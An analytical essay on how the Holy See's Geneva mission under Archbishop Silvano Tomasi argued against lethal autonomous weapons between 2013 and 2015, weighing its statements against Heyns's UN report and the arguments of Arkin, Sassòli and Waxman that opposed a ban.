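# The Holy See's Geneva mission on autonomous weapons under Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, 2013–2015

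## From the 2013 UN report to the Holy See's first statement

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States first debated them at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2013. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy in its own name and keeps a permanent mission in Geneva. The mission's head, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, argued in a handful of short texts between November 2013 and April 2015 that machines must not decide whom to kill in war.

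### The mission and its two forums

Tomasi's background was in migration. According to the Holy See Press Office's biography, *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*, he earned a doctorate in sociology at Fordham University in New York, founded the Center for Migration Studies and edited its journal, and later served as the pope's ambassador to Ethiopia and Eritrea. He was the Holy See's Permanent Observer in Geneva from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016, and had held the post for a decade when autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda. The mission's attaché for disarmament, Fr Antoine Abi Ghanem, later published an explanation of its first statement on the subject.

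The Holy See is an observer at the UN, not a member state. At the UN Human Rights Council, where the 2013 debate took place, it can speak but has no vote. It has a higher standing under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which it is a full party. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, and UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among them. In a declaration on a later protocol, the Holy See (2005) gave 16 June 1997 as the date on which it acceded to the convention and its first four protocols. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, gives 22 July 1997 for the blinding-laser protocol. The earlier date is probably that of the Holy See's own act of accession,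 and the later one that of the deposit of the papers with the UN. The CCW decides by consensus, so any party, including the Holy See, can block a decision.

Both forums dealt with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Where no specific rule applies, the Martens Clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

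A year before he first spoke about autonomous weapons at the CCW, Tomasi told its parties that obeying the law was not enough. *Statement of Archbishop Tomasi on Conventional Weapons* (Tomasi, 2012) dealt with bombs, rockets and other explosives in towns, and did not mention drones or robots. "Formal legality is not the only condition of acceptability," he said. He argued that an attack could satisfy proportionality and still be unacceptable by current standards of human dignity and human rights. Because the delegation already held lawful attacks to a further moral test, it had part of a reply to the best-known defence of autonomous weapons, which is that they might one day obey the law better than soldiers do.

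### Heyns's report

*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) put the subject before governments. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, then held that UN post as an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. He defined "lethal autonomous robotics" as robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, used this definition, so he could treat it as common ground. He added that autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will or moral agency.

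Heyns placed weapons on a scale of human control. A drone has a human "in the loop", who fires. Supervised autonomy puts the human "on the loop", watching and able to override. Heyns doubted that such supervision would give much control, because the machine may work in nanoseconds and on information the supervisor cannot access. In those circumstances he counted the weapon as autonomous. He also wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with his own list of existing systems. That list includes Israel's Harpy, a "Fire-and-Forget" weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters.

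Heyns presented the case for such weapons fairly. They react faster than people and can keep operating when an enemy cuts their communications. They do not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and they do not rape. They can leave a digital record for investigators. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Proponents he cited held that a machine should be judged against the conduct of the humans it would replace, "not always a very high standard". Some thought that if a robot complied better with IHL, commanders might have a duty to use it, much as human rights groups had said of smart bombs.

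Heyns raised several kinds of objection to this. Distinction often depends on reading intentions, for example to tell whether a soldier is surrendering or whether a man out of uniform is taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality depends on value judgements that lawyers describe with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith", and he was unsure whether anyone could program these judgements. He thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a plain-clothes combatant might not.

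Better engineering would not answer Heyns's other objections. A government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. Programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians may also all escape responsibility. Command responsibility, the usual legal tool, requires that the commander knew or should have known of a coming crime, and a commander may not understand the machine well enough to foresee one. Heyns suggested solutions, such as assigning responsibility in advance or requiring a recording of every lethal use. If none of them worked, he thought the lack of accountability alone would make the weapon unlawful.

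Heyns then supposed that the practical objections had been met, and that the weapons obeyed IHL and on average saved lives. He asked whether it would still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", whether the targets were enemy fighters or civilians. He called this question overriding, because if such killing is wrong in itself, no level of technical competence can justify it. He argued that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. "Machines lack morality and mortality," he wrote, and so should not have powers of life and death. He also feared that machines would be held only to the legal minimum. Soldiers can commit atrocities, but they can also show more mercy than the law demands, and a machine calibrated to the legal minimum cannot.

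These pages lean heavily towards the answer that it is wrong, yet the conclusions do not adopt it. Heyns ended by placing the burden of proof on those who wish to deploy the weapons, who must show that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted". Some uses might therefore be allowed, which a firm answer to his overriding question would have ruled out. His recommendations also left that possibility open. He asked each state to declare a moratorium on at least making, testing, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using the weapons, to last until states had agreed on an international framework. The list does not include research. He also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel, with ethicists and philosophers alongside lawyers, engineers and soldiers, to report within a year.

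### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report to the Council on 30 May. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) is the fullest record of the replies, which Wareham transcribed from the UN's broadcast. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups launched that April to seek a ban. Pakistan went further than Heyns and proposed a ban, citing the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and said it had no plans to support a ban. The United States said the issue was not entirely new, since its decades-old Aegis and Patriot missile defences could meet Heyns's definition when operating in a supervised mode. Much of the rest of the discussion was about which forum should take up the issue.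 The European Union, the United States and others wanted it handled outside the Human Rights Council, and France and Brazil named the CCW as a suitable forum.

The Holy See does not appear in the transcript or among the speakers in UN Geneva's summary, *Human Rights Council Holds Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions*. Its absence does not mean much, because the same session also dealt with people displaced within their own countries, a subject close to Tomasi's whole career, and the Holy See did not speak on that either.

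The mission was still following the issue. Wareham lists the Holy See among the delegations at a briefing that the campaign held at the UN on 28 May, two days before the debate. One of the two main speakers was the philosopher Peter Asaro. Heyns had used his argument that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to kill, so any death without one is arbitrary. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) lists states' first public statements and dates the Holy See's to 14 November 2013. There is no record of the Holy See replying directly to Heyns's report.

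### The statement of 14 November 2013

That first statement came at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. Tomasi (2013) began *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* with a single paragraph on autonomous weapons. He said the most critical problem was that "pre-programmed, automated technical systems" cannot judge morally whether someone should live or die, and cannot respect human rights or meet the demands of humanity. He supported the French chairman's proposal for a mandate to start discussing the matter. Nearly all the rest of the statement was about armed drones.

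In *Remarks on the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*, Abi Ghanem explained this choice by saying that autonomous weapons would have their own talks in 2014, while drones "already kill" and leaving them aside would be counterproductive. This explanation partly relies on hindsight, since on 14 November the talks were still a proposal that any party could have blocked. But it fits the mission's priorities, as the mission had spent the previous year's meeting on the victims of weapons already in use. An accompanying post, Just Security's *Introduction to the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*, called the speech the Holy See's first public statement on armed drones and said that the debate on autonomy had opened current drone use to criticism among governments.

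Tomasi accepted that drones are more accurate and reduce the danger to the user's own forces, and he did not call them unlawful. He objected first that states publish too little about strikes for the civilian toll to be easily established, and that nobody can verify compliance with the law if vital data stay secret. He cited "credible sources" for high civilian casualties but did not name any. He also asked who bears responsibility when the pilot sits thousands of miles away. Distance is a weak reason for that concern, because a remote pilot is as identifiable as one in a cockpit and has the same chain of command. Tomasi's stronger argument was that software now performs several steps in finding and attacking a target, which makes it harder to determine whose error caused a wrongful death.

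Returning to automation in general, Tomasi said that a decision over life and death is one for which "a person, capable of moral reasoning, is uniquely suited", whereas an automated system relies on its programming and has no "innate capacity to tell right from wrong". He warned that even a drone with a human in the loop could lose its human component in practice if operators lacked training, information or "reasonable and sufficient time" to decide. He said, again without giving evidence, that operators had not necessarily been given these. In May, the UK had sharply distinguished drones, which people aim and fire, from autonomous weapons, which operate without a person doing either. Tomasi also called the two distinct, but suggested that poor working conditions could erode the distinction.

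He closed by warning of two longer-term dangers. Low risk to one side might make war more attractive, and the precedents set by the first users of drones would matter more as the technology spread.

### The burnout figure

The speech's figure for burnout among drone pilots needs correcting. Tomasi argued that remote killing also harms the operator, and cited an unnamed study in which "nearly 30 percent of drone pilots" experienced burnout, which the military supposedly defined as "an existential crisis".

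The words closely follow a report for the American broadcaster NPR, *High levels of ‘burnout’ in U.S. drone pilots* (Martin, 2011), which described a new Pentagon study. Almost 30 percent of the pilots surveyed suffered from what the military calls burnout. The "existential crisis" comes from a different part of the same broadcast, carried by the station KAZU (2011). In that part, Colonel Kent McDonald, a co-author of the study, was describing crew members who have to kill someone, or watch it happen, and then rethink aspects of their lives. He was not defining burnout. The two remarks were merged at some point between the broadcast and the speech.

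The study was a survey by the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine. The Los Angeles Times' *Stress of combat reaches drone crews* (2012) reported that it covered 900 crew members in 2010 and 2011, and that 46 percent of active-duty drone pilots reported high stress and 29 percent reported emotional exhaustion or burnout. The percentage in the speech is therefore accurate as a measure of how tired and stressed pilots said they were. The researchers linked these symptoms more often to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*. Khan (2011), in *As Drone Use Surges, Pilots Report High Stress Levels*, also pointed to long hours and staff shortages.

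The figure therefore gives little support to Tomasi's claim that killing at a distance damages the person who does it. He could have used it better a few sentences earlier, because exhausted crews on erratic shifts are poorly placed to make the careful ethical decisions he wanted from them.

### How the statement compares with Heyns

Tomasi did not name Heyns or his report, but much of the ground is the same.

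| Matter | Heyns, April 2013 | Tomasi, November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons discussed | Autonomous weapons, with drones for comparison | Mostly armed drones |
| Benefits conceded | Speed, precision, no anger or fear, a record for investigators | Accuracy, less risk to the user's forces |
| Accountability | Possible vacuum; several legal remedies | Blurred responsibility; calls for openness |
| Human supervision | An override may be too slow to matter | Operators need training, information and time |
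| Resort to war | Easier for a side that risks no soldiers | More attractive when one side runs little risk |
| Proliferation | To other states, armed groups and criminals | Worse if early users set bad precedents |
| Demand | National moratoria and an expert panel | Expert talks under the CCW |

The overlap does not prove that the Holy See borrowed from Heyns's report, because most of these arguments were in circulation before he collected them and the mission had heard some directly from the campaign. The differences are a better guide to the Holy See's position at this stage.

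Tomasi was bolder than Heyns on the moral question but asked for less. Heyns asked whether delegating the decision is wrong in itself and left the answer formally open, while Tomasi came close to giving one when he said that persons are uniquely suited to decide. Both men urged "great caution", but Heyns also called for a moratorium, while Tomasi called only for talks. He did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, or even a pause in their development, in the November text.

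The argument behind the bolder claim is also weak. Tomasi argued that a machine follows its programming and has no innate sense of right and wrong. This shows that it does not do what a conscientious soldier does, but not that civilians would be worse off. He did not address here the soldier who shoots out of panic or revenge, the example on which the other side relied. To defend his claim, he needed a reason why how the decision is made matters apart from its results. Heyns had sketched one, that somebody must take responsibility for each death, and had applied it to enemy fighters too, while Tomasi spoke mainly of civilians and operators.

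Heyns had distinguished automatic machines, which work in structured and predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which act in open settings and may behave unpredictably. Tomasi's statement also describes the systems as "pre-programmed to respond to given data inputs", which sounds more like automatic machines. This description leaves out unpredictability, which may be a large part of what makes LAWS troubling.

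### The mandate of 15 November 2013

The day after Tomasi spoke, the CCW's parties adopted the mandate by consensus. Under the text, which Wareham reproduces, the chairperson would convene experts for four days of informal talks, from 13 to 16 May 2014, on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", as far as they related to the convention's aims. He would then report on the discussions under his own responsibility. In October, sixteen states had already spoken in favour of taking the subject to the CCW at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, wrote the proposal and chaired the meeting that adopted it.

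The decision gave the Holy See the talks it had asked for, but Heyns got much less than he had wanted. He had proposed a panel, convened by human rights officials, that would propose a framework and make concrete recommendations. Disarmament diplomats would instead hold the CCW meeting, which had no power to negotiate, and no moratorium would be in force while they talked. The mandate did not cover drones, the main subject of Tomasi's speech. When he next addressed the parties, on the opening day of the experts' meeting in May 2014, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

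## The Holy See's case in May 2014

The first international meeting devoted to autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance, and Wareham counted 86 governments, twelve of them observers. France's Simon-Michel chaired again. The delegates had no power to make decisions, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reported that they issued no formal outcome. Simon-Michel circulated a four-page summary instead. The CCW's annual meeting in November would decide whether to continue.

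Governments spoke first, and invited experts then opened sessions on technology, ethics, law and military operations. The Holy See is ninth in Wareham's list of opening speakers, between Australia and India. The campaign counted Tomasi's speech as a call for a ban, although the word "ban" does not appear in it.

The speech, which Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives in full, is about a thousand words long. It contains six arguments, which Tomasi neither numbered nor kept apart. With their premises written out, they are:

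1. **Law.** Applying the law of war takes human qualities. Machines lack them, so machines cannot comply.
2. **Moral reasoning.** A decision to kill calls for compassion, insight and moral reasoning. No program can supply these, so even a machine that obeyed the law should not make the decision.
3. **Accountability.** Somebody must answer for an unlawful killing. If a machine makes the decision, nobody can hold anyone sufficiently accountable.
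4. **Resort to war.** Losses among its own soldiers make a country hesitate to fight. Autonomous weapons remove those losses, so wars will start too easily.
5. **Proliferation.** Large states will build the weapons first and others will copy them, so any advantage will be brief and the spread wide.
6. **Early action.** States can stop a weapon more easily before it spreads, as they did with blinding lasers, so they should act now.

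### Whether a machine could obey the law

Tomasi said that to comply with IHL, autonomous weapons "would require human qualities that they inherently lack". He said that distinguishing a civilian from a combatant, or weighing military gain against human suffering, was "not reducible to technical matters of programming". Human Rights Watch (2012) had raised the same objection eighteen months earlier. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey repeated it on the afternoon of Tomasi's speech, telling the meeting that there was no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian deaths. But Sharkey said only that machines could not comply in the foreseeable future. Tomasi set no time limit and offered no evidence that the limitation was inherent.

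Without that word, the argument is a prediction about engineering, and others predict the opposite. Heller (2023) expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than human soldiers do.

Tomasi also pictured a machine that follows rules someone has written for it. In de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a later volume that reprints the speech, the Belgian scholar Dominique Lambert describes machines that find patterns in data and develop their own categories. Such a machine might still be unable to judge proportionality, but the difficulty of writing that judgement down as rules no longer settles the question. This argument weakens as machines get better at recognising people and interpreting situations.

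### Why obeying the law would not be enough

In his argument from moral reasoning, Tomasi granted that machines could make battlefield decisions "in compliance with IHL", which he denied in his legal argument. His "fundamental question" was whether such machines could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and he said "the answer is no."

Tomasi considered one technical remedy, an "ethical governor", which is software meant to block unlawful attacks. He said that programming a weapon to "technically comply" with distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient". The American roboticist Ronald Arkin urged research into ethical military robots in the same room that afternoon. Even complete success in that research would not answer Tomasi's objection, because a governor would only make the machine lawful, and he objected to the absence of a human being from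 the decision.

Wooden (2014), in *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems*, reported for Catholic News Service that the weapons could never comply with international human rights law. She had misread the abbreviation IHL, which stands for international humanitarian law. She also presented Tomasi's question, which assumed that the weapons could comply, as a prediction that they could not.

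Tomasi did not make clear why the missing qualities matter. Compassion might matter for its results, because a soldier sometimes spares a person whom the law would allow him to kill. An engineer could then reply by giving the machine stricter rules than the law's, and the argument would depend on technology after all. Alternatively, a killing might be worse when nobody who understands what a life is worth has decided on it, even if the same people die. Tomasi's conclusion requires this second argument, the only one that would hold however well the machine behaved, but he did not explain it.

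Peter Asaro, the philosopher who had briefed delegations the year before, told the meeting on its second day that the laws of war are based on recognising the humans whose lives are about to be lost. Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both of the mission, later wrote in the editorial to the volume that for a machine a human person is "only a set of numbers", interchangeable with anything else. All three at least identify a wrong, which is killing people without recognising them as people.

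This wrong may not be unique to autonomous weapons, however. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally much different from being killed by a human combatant. They also ask whether the same concerns apply to human-guided long-distance weapons. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims individually either.

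Tomasi said that autonomous weapons have, "like drones, a huge deficit" that respect for international humanitarian law alone cannot address. But a drone has a pilot, who is capable of compassion and moral reasoning, so the deficit cannot simply be the lack of a human who decides. It might be distance from the victim, but he did not say so.

The argument has nevertheless lasted. Human Rights Watch argued in a later report, quoted by Common Dreams, that concerns about human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

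### The claim that people are averse to killing

To support his point about compassion, Tomasi said that studies of soldiers had found people to be "innately averse to taking life", and that this reluctance sometimes surfaces as compassion even in war. He did not name a study. The second copy of the text, Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), does not cite one either, and the reprint in the mission's volume has no footnotes.

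A very similar sentence, this time with sources, appears in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, published the same month. It quotes Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer whose book *On Killing* (1995) describes an intense resistance to killing in most people. Grossman relied heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, who interviewed American infantry in groups after combat in the Second World War. Marshall reported in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 25 percent of soldiers would fire their weapons. He did not attribute this to cowardice, because many of those who did not fire took great risks to rescue comrades or carry messages. Tomasi may have had this research in mind, but nothing in his text confirms it.

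Marshall's figure is unreliable. The Canadian military historian Engen (2023) summarises the case against it in an essay that dates from 2008. Marshall's assistants could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired, and his surviving field notebooks contain no sign of the tallies needed to calculate such a percentage. The historian Roger Spiller called the numbers an invention. A defender in American Heritage conceded that Marshall had not gathered his statistics scientifically, but thought his generalisations held "the essence of truth".

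Engen also read more than 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during 1944 and 1945, soon after leaving combat. No officer mentioned soldiers failing to fire. A few mentioned men who took little part in the fighting, but the usual complaint was that troops fired too much, wasting ammunition and giving away their positions. This evidence concerns only one army and rests largely on what officers did not report, but it is hard to believe that they would have overlooked three-quarters of their riflemen refusing to shoot.

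Engen goes further and doubts that any innate resistance to killing exists. He points to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65 percent of subjects were willing to give a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock because an authority told them to. This shows how easily people can overcome a reluctance to kill, but not that they have none. Engen allows that people may have an ethical resistance shaped by thought and upbringing. Marshall's explanation was similar. According to History News Network, he held that civilisation gives the normal man a "fear of aggression".

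The weak word in Tomasi's sentence is therefore "innately", and he did not need it, because his argument works if soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, whatever its source. But the research usually cited for his claim creates a different problem. Marshall reported that after the US Army changed its training, the share of men firing rose to 55 percent in Korea and above 90 percent in Vietnam. If those figures are right, armies have already trained away much of the restraint that Tomasi hoped human soldiers would bring to the battlefield. Otherwise, the best-known evidence for that restraint is unreliable.

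An aversion to killing can also be a reason to use machines. Simmons (2016) argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the severity of post-traumatic stress among drone pilots, and rejects a treaty ban. Tomasi had also raised the psychological harm to pilots in November 2013.

### Accountability, easier wars and copying

In the speech's one sentence on accountability, Tomasi said that handing the decision to a machine creates an "accountability vacuum" in which it is impossible to hold anyone "sufficiently accountable" for violations of the law. He did not say what level of accountability would be sufficient, or discuss the remedies that Heyns had listed.

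*Shaking the Foundations* sets out the missing steps much as Heyns had, though mainly with police use in mind. Nobody can punish a machine, and the people behind it would probably escape liability unless they made or used it with clear intent to commit a crime. In the United States, defence contractors generally have immunity for the design of weapons. Much of this depends on present law, which governments could change, and on how unpredictable the machines are. A more predictable weapon would leave its commander with fewer excuses. Technical and legal progress could therefore weaken the accountability argument more than Tomasi's "impossible" suggests.

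Better machines would strengthen Tomasi's argument about the resort to war. The more robots replace soldiers, the fewer casualties and "tales of horror" reach the public at home, and he considered the political effect of such losses an important deterrent to hasty military action. He offered no historical evidence that wars become more frequent as they become safer for one side. The reasoning also applies to cruise missiles, drones and even good armour, so he needed to show that autonomy itself makes a large difference. He granted that a state may legitimately reduce the risk to its forces, which makes it harder to say at what point reducing that risk becomes wrong.

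Tomasi added that the technology removes war's "reliance on soldierly virtues", but did not say which virtues he meant. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) explains more fully how this could happen. Soldiers acquire military virtues largely by repeated practice on the job. If machines take over the practice, the virtues decline, which Güneysu calls moral deskilling. The loss would then affect how the remaining human soldiers behave, as well as the decisions that machines had taken over.

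Tomasi responded to the argument that if we do not develop this technology, someone else will. He said that complex systems were probably beyond smaller states and armed groups, but that copying them would not be extremely difficult once large states had built them. Military inventions "from crossbows to drones", he said, had given their inventors only a temporary advantage. This is a good reason for a large state not to count on keeping its lead. His argument also implies that restraint by a few governments could delay the weapons for everyone. It offers little reassurance to a large state that fears another large state, which could develop the weapons without copying anyone. Such a state would want to know that its rivals were bound too, and Tomasi did call for a multilateral approach.

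### The case for acting early

Tomasi cited the CCW's own Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons to show that states could act before the technology progressed and spread. The comparison was common at the meeting, and Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN in Geneva, had made it that morning. Møller (2014), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, called the protocol "an example to be followed again" and the meeting "only a first step".

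The laser precedent shows that the convention's parties can prohibit a weapon before anyone uses it in war, but the case for treating autonomous weapons the same way depends on Tomasi's earlier arguments. He also invoked the "principle of precaution", which calls for preventive measures while the danger is still uncertain. Anyone who accepts that killing by machine is wrong in itself does not need this principle, but it is useful for persuading governments that doubt the moral claim and worry instead about accidents, arms races or consequences that, as he put it, "we cannot possibly foresee".

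### What he granted, and how little of it was religious

Tomasi said in the speech that autonomy may benefit humanity in many fields, but its move beyond surveillance and intelligence-gathering into "actually engaging human targets" troubled him most. He cited unnamed military experts who value robots for disposing of bombs, evacuating the wounded and surveying a battle scene, but who are deeply troubled by delegating decisions to kill. He also admitted that "imperfect human beings may not perfectly apply" compassion and insight in the heat of war. This mild wording is the closest he came to addressing soldiers who kill civilians in panic or revenge, a problem he had not addressed in November.

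Hardly anything in the text is explicitly religious. Tomasi did not mention God, scripture, the pope or the Catholic tradition on just war, and he did not use the word "dignity". The closest he came to church language was a reference to "the whole human family". One reason may be that he had no existing doctrine on these weapons to cite. Alice de La Rochefoucauld, introducing the Holy See's documents in the later volume, writes that Catholic social teaching had not previously addressed them specifically, although its general principles applied.

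Secular language also suited the audience, since a government of any faith or none could adopt the whole statement. But it weakened the argument from moral reasoning. A religious account of the human person might have explained why a human being has to make the decision to kill, and Tomasi offered no secular explanation instead. He also did not use the Martens Clause, although other speakers at the meeting cited it many times and its "principles of humanity" would have given his central moral claim some legal basis.

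## The case against a ban, and where the two sides part

At the Geneva meeting in May 2014, the case against a ban came mainly from academics invited to open the sessions. No government vigorously defended autonomous weapons, although Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their advantages. In an exchange with Noel Sharkey on 13 May, a few hours after Tomasi spoke, the roboticist Ronald Arkin told delegates that the human being was "the weakest point in the kill chain".

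### Machines that behave better than soldiers

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin begins with why soldiers commit war crimes. They do so to avenge heavy losses, under weak leaders or unclear orders, under pressure for a high body count, and sometimes because they enjoy the power to kill. About 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped these crimes. Arkin quotes Dave Grossman's *On Killing* on atrocity, though Human Rights Watch cited the same book as evidence that people resist killing.

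A commander can sacrifice a robot, so the robot can hold its fire while unsure of a target. Arkin expects it to have better senses than a soldier, including radar that penetrates walls. It would also be free of what he calls scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving beside soldiers could also report their crimes, and the soldiers might behave better if they knew this.

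Arkin, the best-known advocate of these weapons, made modest claims for them. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he thought robots could obey the law better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". He had in mind narrow tasks in wars between states, not the counterinsurgencies of the day. He called a ban premature but backed Heyns's moratorium, a pause that Tomasi had not requested in November 2013. Arkin thought there might be a moral duty to use the robots if they eventually proved better than soldiers.

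Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, reached a similar view from what he had seen of war. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he says he had encountered so many violations by people that his first feeling about robots was hope. He writes that "only human beings can be inhuman" and takes the line "Robots do not rape" from Heyns's report. He would sooner trust an engineer in a peaceful workplace to respect the law than a soldier under fire.

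Sassòli attached conditions. States would have to clarify when makers and programmers are accountable, and agree on how to compare a machine's performance with a person's. Someone would also have to keep updating the machine's data on the military advantage at stake, because a target's value changes during a battle. At the meeting, he said predictability was imperative.

The two men's argument works best for armies that want to obey the law. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the expert group that Sharkey chaired, replied that rape is often state policy. Belarus gave the hypothetical example of a government that regards every adult in an enemy country as a potential soldier and programs its weapons accordingly. A machine would carry out that order without hesitation, even though it felt no hatred. Arkin mentions that armed forces may not want robots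 with a right to refuse orders, but without that right, his robot could obey the law only if its commander did.

### The law as it stands

Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor and former official in the George W. Bush administration, told the meeting that a ban was unnecessary and inappropriate. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) gives the fuller argument. Daniel Reisner had headed the Israeli military's international law department. Waxman and his co-authors treat a weapon as unlawful in itself if its nature makes it indiscriminate, if it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, or if its user cannot control its harmful effects, as with a released virus. They argue that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful under any of these tests, though using an autonomous weapon in a particular place might still be illegal.

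Anderson and colleagues also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Weapons with and without a human override have much the same design, so an army could remove the human by changing the software, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. States that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, and everyone else would lose whatever protection for civilians the technology might have offered.

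Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also considered existing law adequate. He proposed that governments write guidance for the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and that they look for agreement on ethical limits. The United States asked on what basis anyone could declare a weapon illegal in itself if an army could use it lawfully. Israel wanted each system judged separately and called it "unfounded" to argue that machines could never reach certain capabilities. An army could restrict a weapon to a certain territory, type of target or task, and program it to wait for a human when the situation was unclear.

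That last proposal is the most practical argument anyone made for the weapons, and Tomasi did not answer it directly in his speech. If the machine waits for a person to decide whenever its identification of a target is uncertain, much of the legal objection no longer applies. The machine still has to detect that uncertainty, however, and a system that classifies a farmer as a fighter with high confidence will not refer the decision to a person.

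The reliance on Article 36 reviews was weaker. Heyns wrote, in a passage reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that such a review is "internal introspection, not external inspection" and depends on good faith. Human Rights Watch added in its *Statement on International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that many states hold no reviews and few hold them openly. No speaker on the first legal panel, which included Melzer, Waxman and Sassòli, thought the weapons inherently illegal. Pakistan remarked on this unanimity, and the ICRC said that the panel's conclusions depended on "many assumptions and unknowns".

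### Whether lawful killing is enough

The United States asked the weapons' critics how the ethics would change if autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Wareham records no direct reply from the session's two speakers, Peter Asaro and Dominique Lambert, who had already given their talks. Asaro had argued that meaningful control requires reasoning and deliberation, that a machine cannot reason morally, and that the Geneva Conventions presuppose human judgement. Lambert had called robots "vital" for dirty and dangerous work but wanted no armed robot used without a human in the loop. In notes published by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), Sharkey granted that machines will gradually get better at telling combatants from civilians, but still held that delegating the decision to kill crosses a moral line. None of the three said how many saved lives would change their minds, and for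 Asaro and Lambert probably no number would.

The mission compared armed machines with soldiers in its ethics paper of April 2015, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. It defined empathy as the capacity to be "profoundly touched oneself" by another's misery and to share the burden. A machine would lack this, it argued, even if it could read emotion in a face and behave as if it cared, as the mission expected engineers to claim. In this respect, it wrote, armed machines are "like psychopaths". On soldiers who lose control, the mission called it "demonstrable" that an officer properly trained in law and human values can make war less barbaric, but it gave no evidence. The mission was comparing a soldier at his best with a robot that feels nothing. A government can learn little from this about the troops and machines it actually has, and the same is true of Arkin's comparison of soldiers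 at their worst with a robot nobody had built.

A more fundamental argument concerns prudence. In the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, this is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases, and people acquire it by experience. The mission compared a soldier's judgement to a judge's. A judge must decide what kind of act the facts amount to, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between rules, and sometimes break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The mission asked, "How could we programme systems that should transgress their own rules?"

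The mission anticipated the reply that machines can learn from examples, and said it could not see how to decide which past situations a machine should learn from. This is still a serious difficulty in war, where there is no agreed set of correct proportionality decisions to train on. But the mission did not address the fact that the same freedom to break rules that lets a soldier spare a lawful target also lets a soldier shoot a prisoner. Anderson and colleagues note that much of the law of war exists to restrain fear, anger and vengeance, so any argument that relies on soldiers' emotions should include those too.

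The mission also criticised "moral machines", weapons with software meant to check their conduct against ethical norms. It said their defenders often choose a utilitarian morality because maximising a total is easy to turn into an algorithm. Somebody must then assign a value to each person's life or well-being, and users dazzled by the machine may forget that anybody made that choice. This warning about hidden assumptions is fair, but it largely doesn't apply to Arkin, who wanted the robot to obey humanitarian law. His argument for deployment was utilitarian, though, since he justified it by the civilian lives it would save. The proportionality rule also already requires human commanders to weigh expected deaths against military gain.

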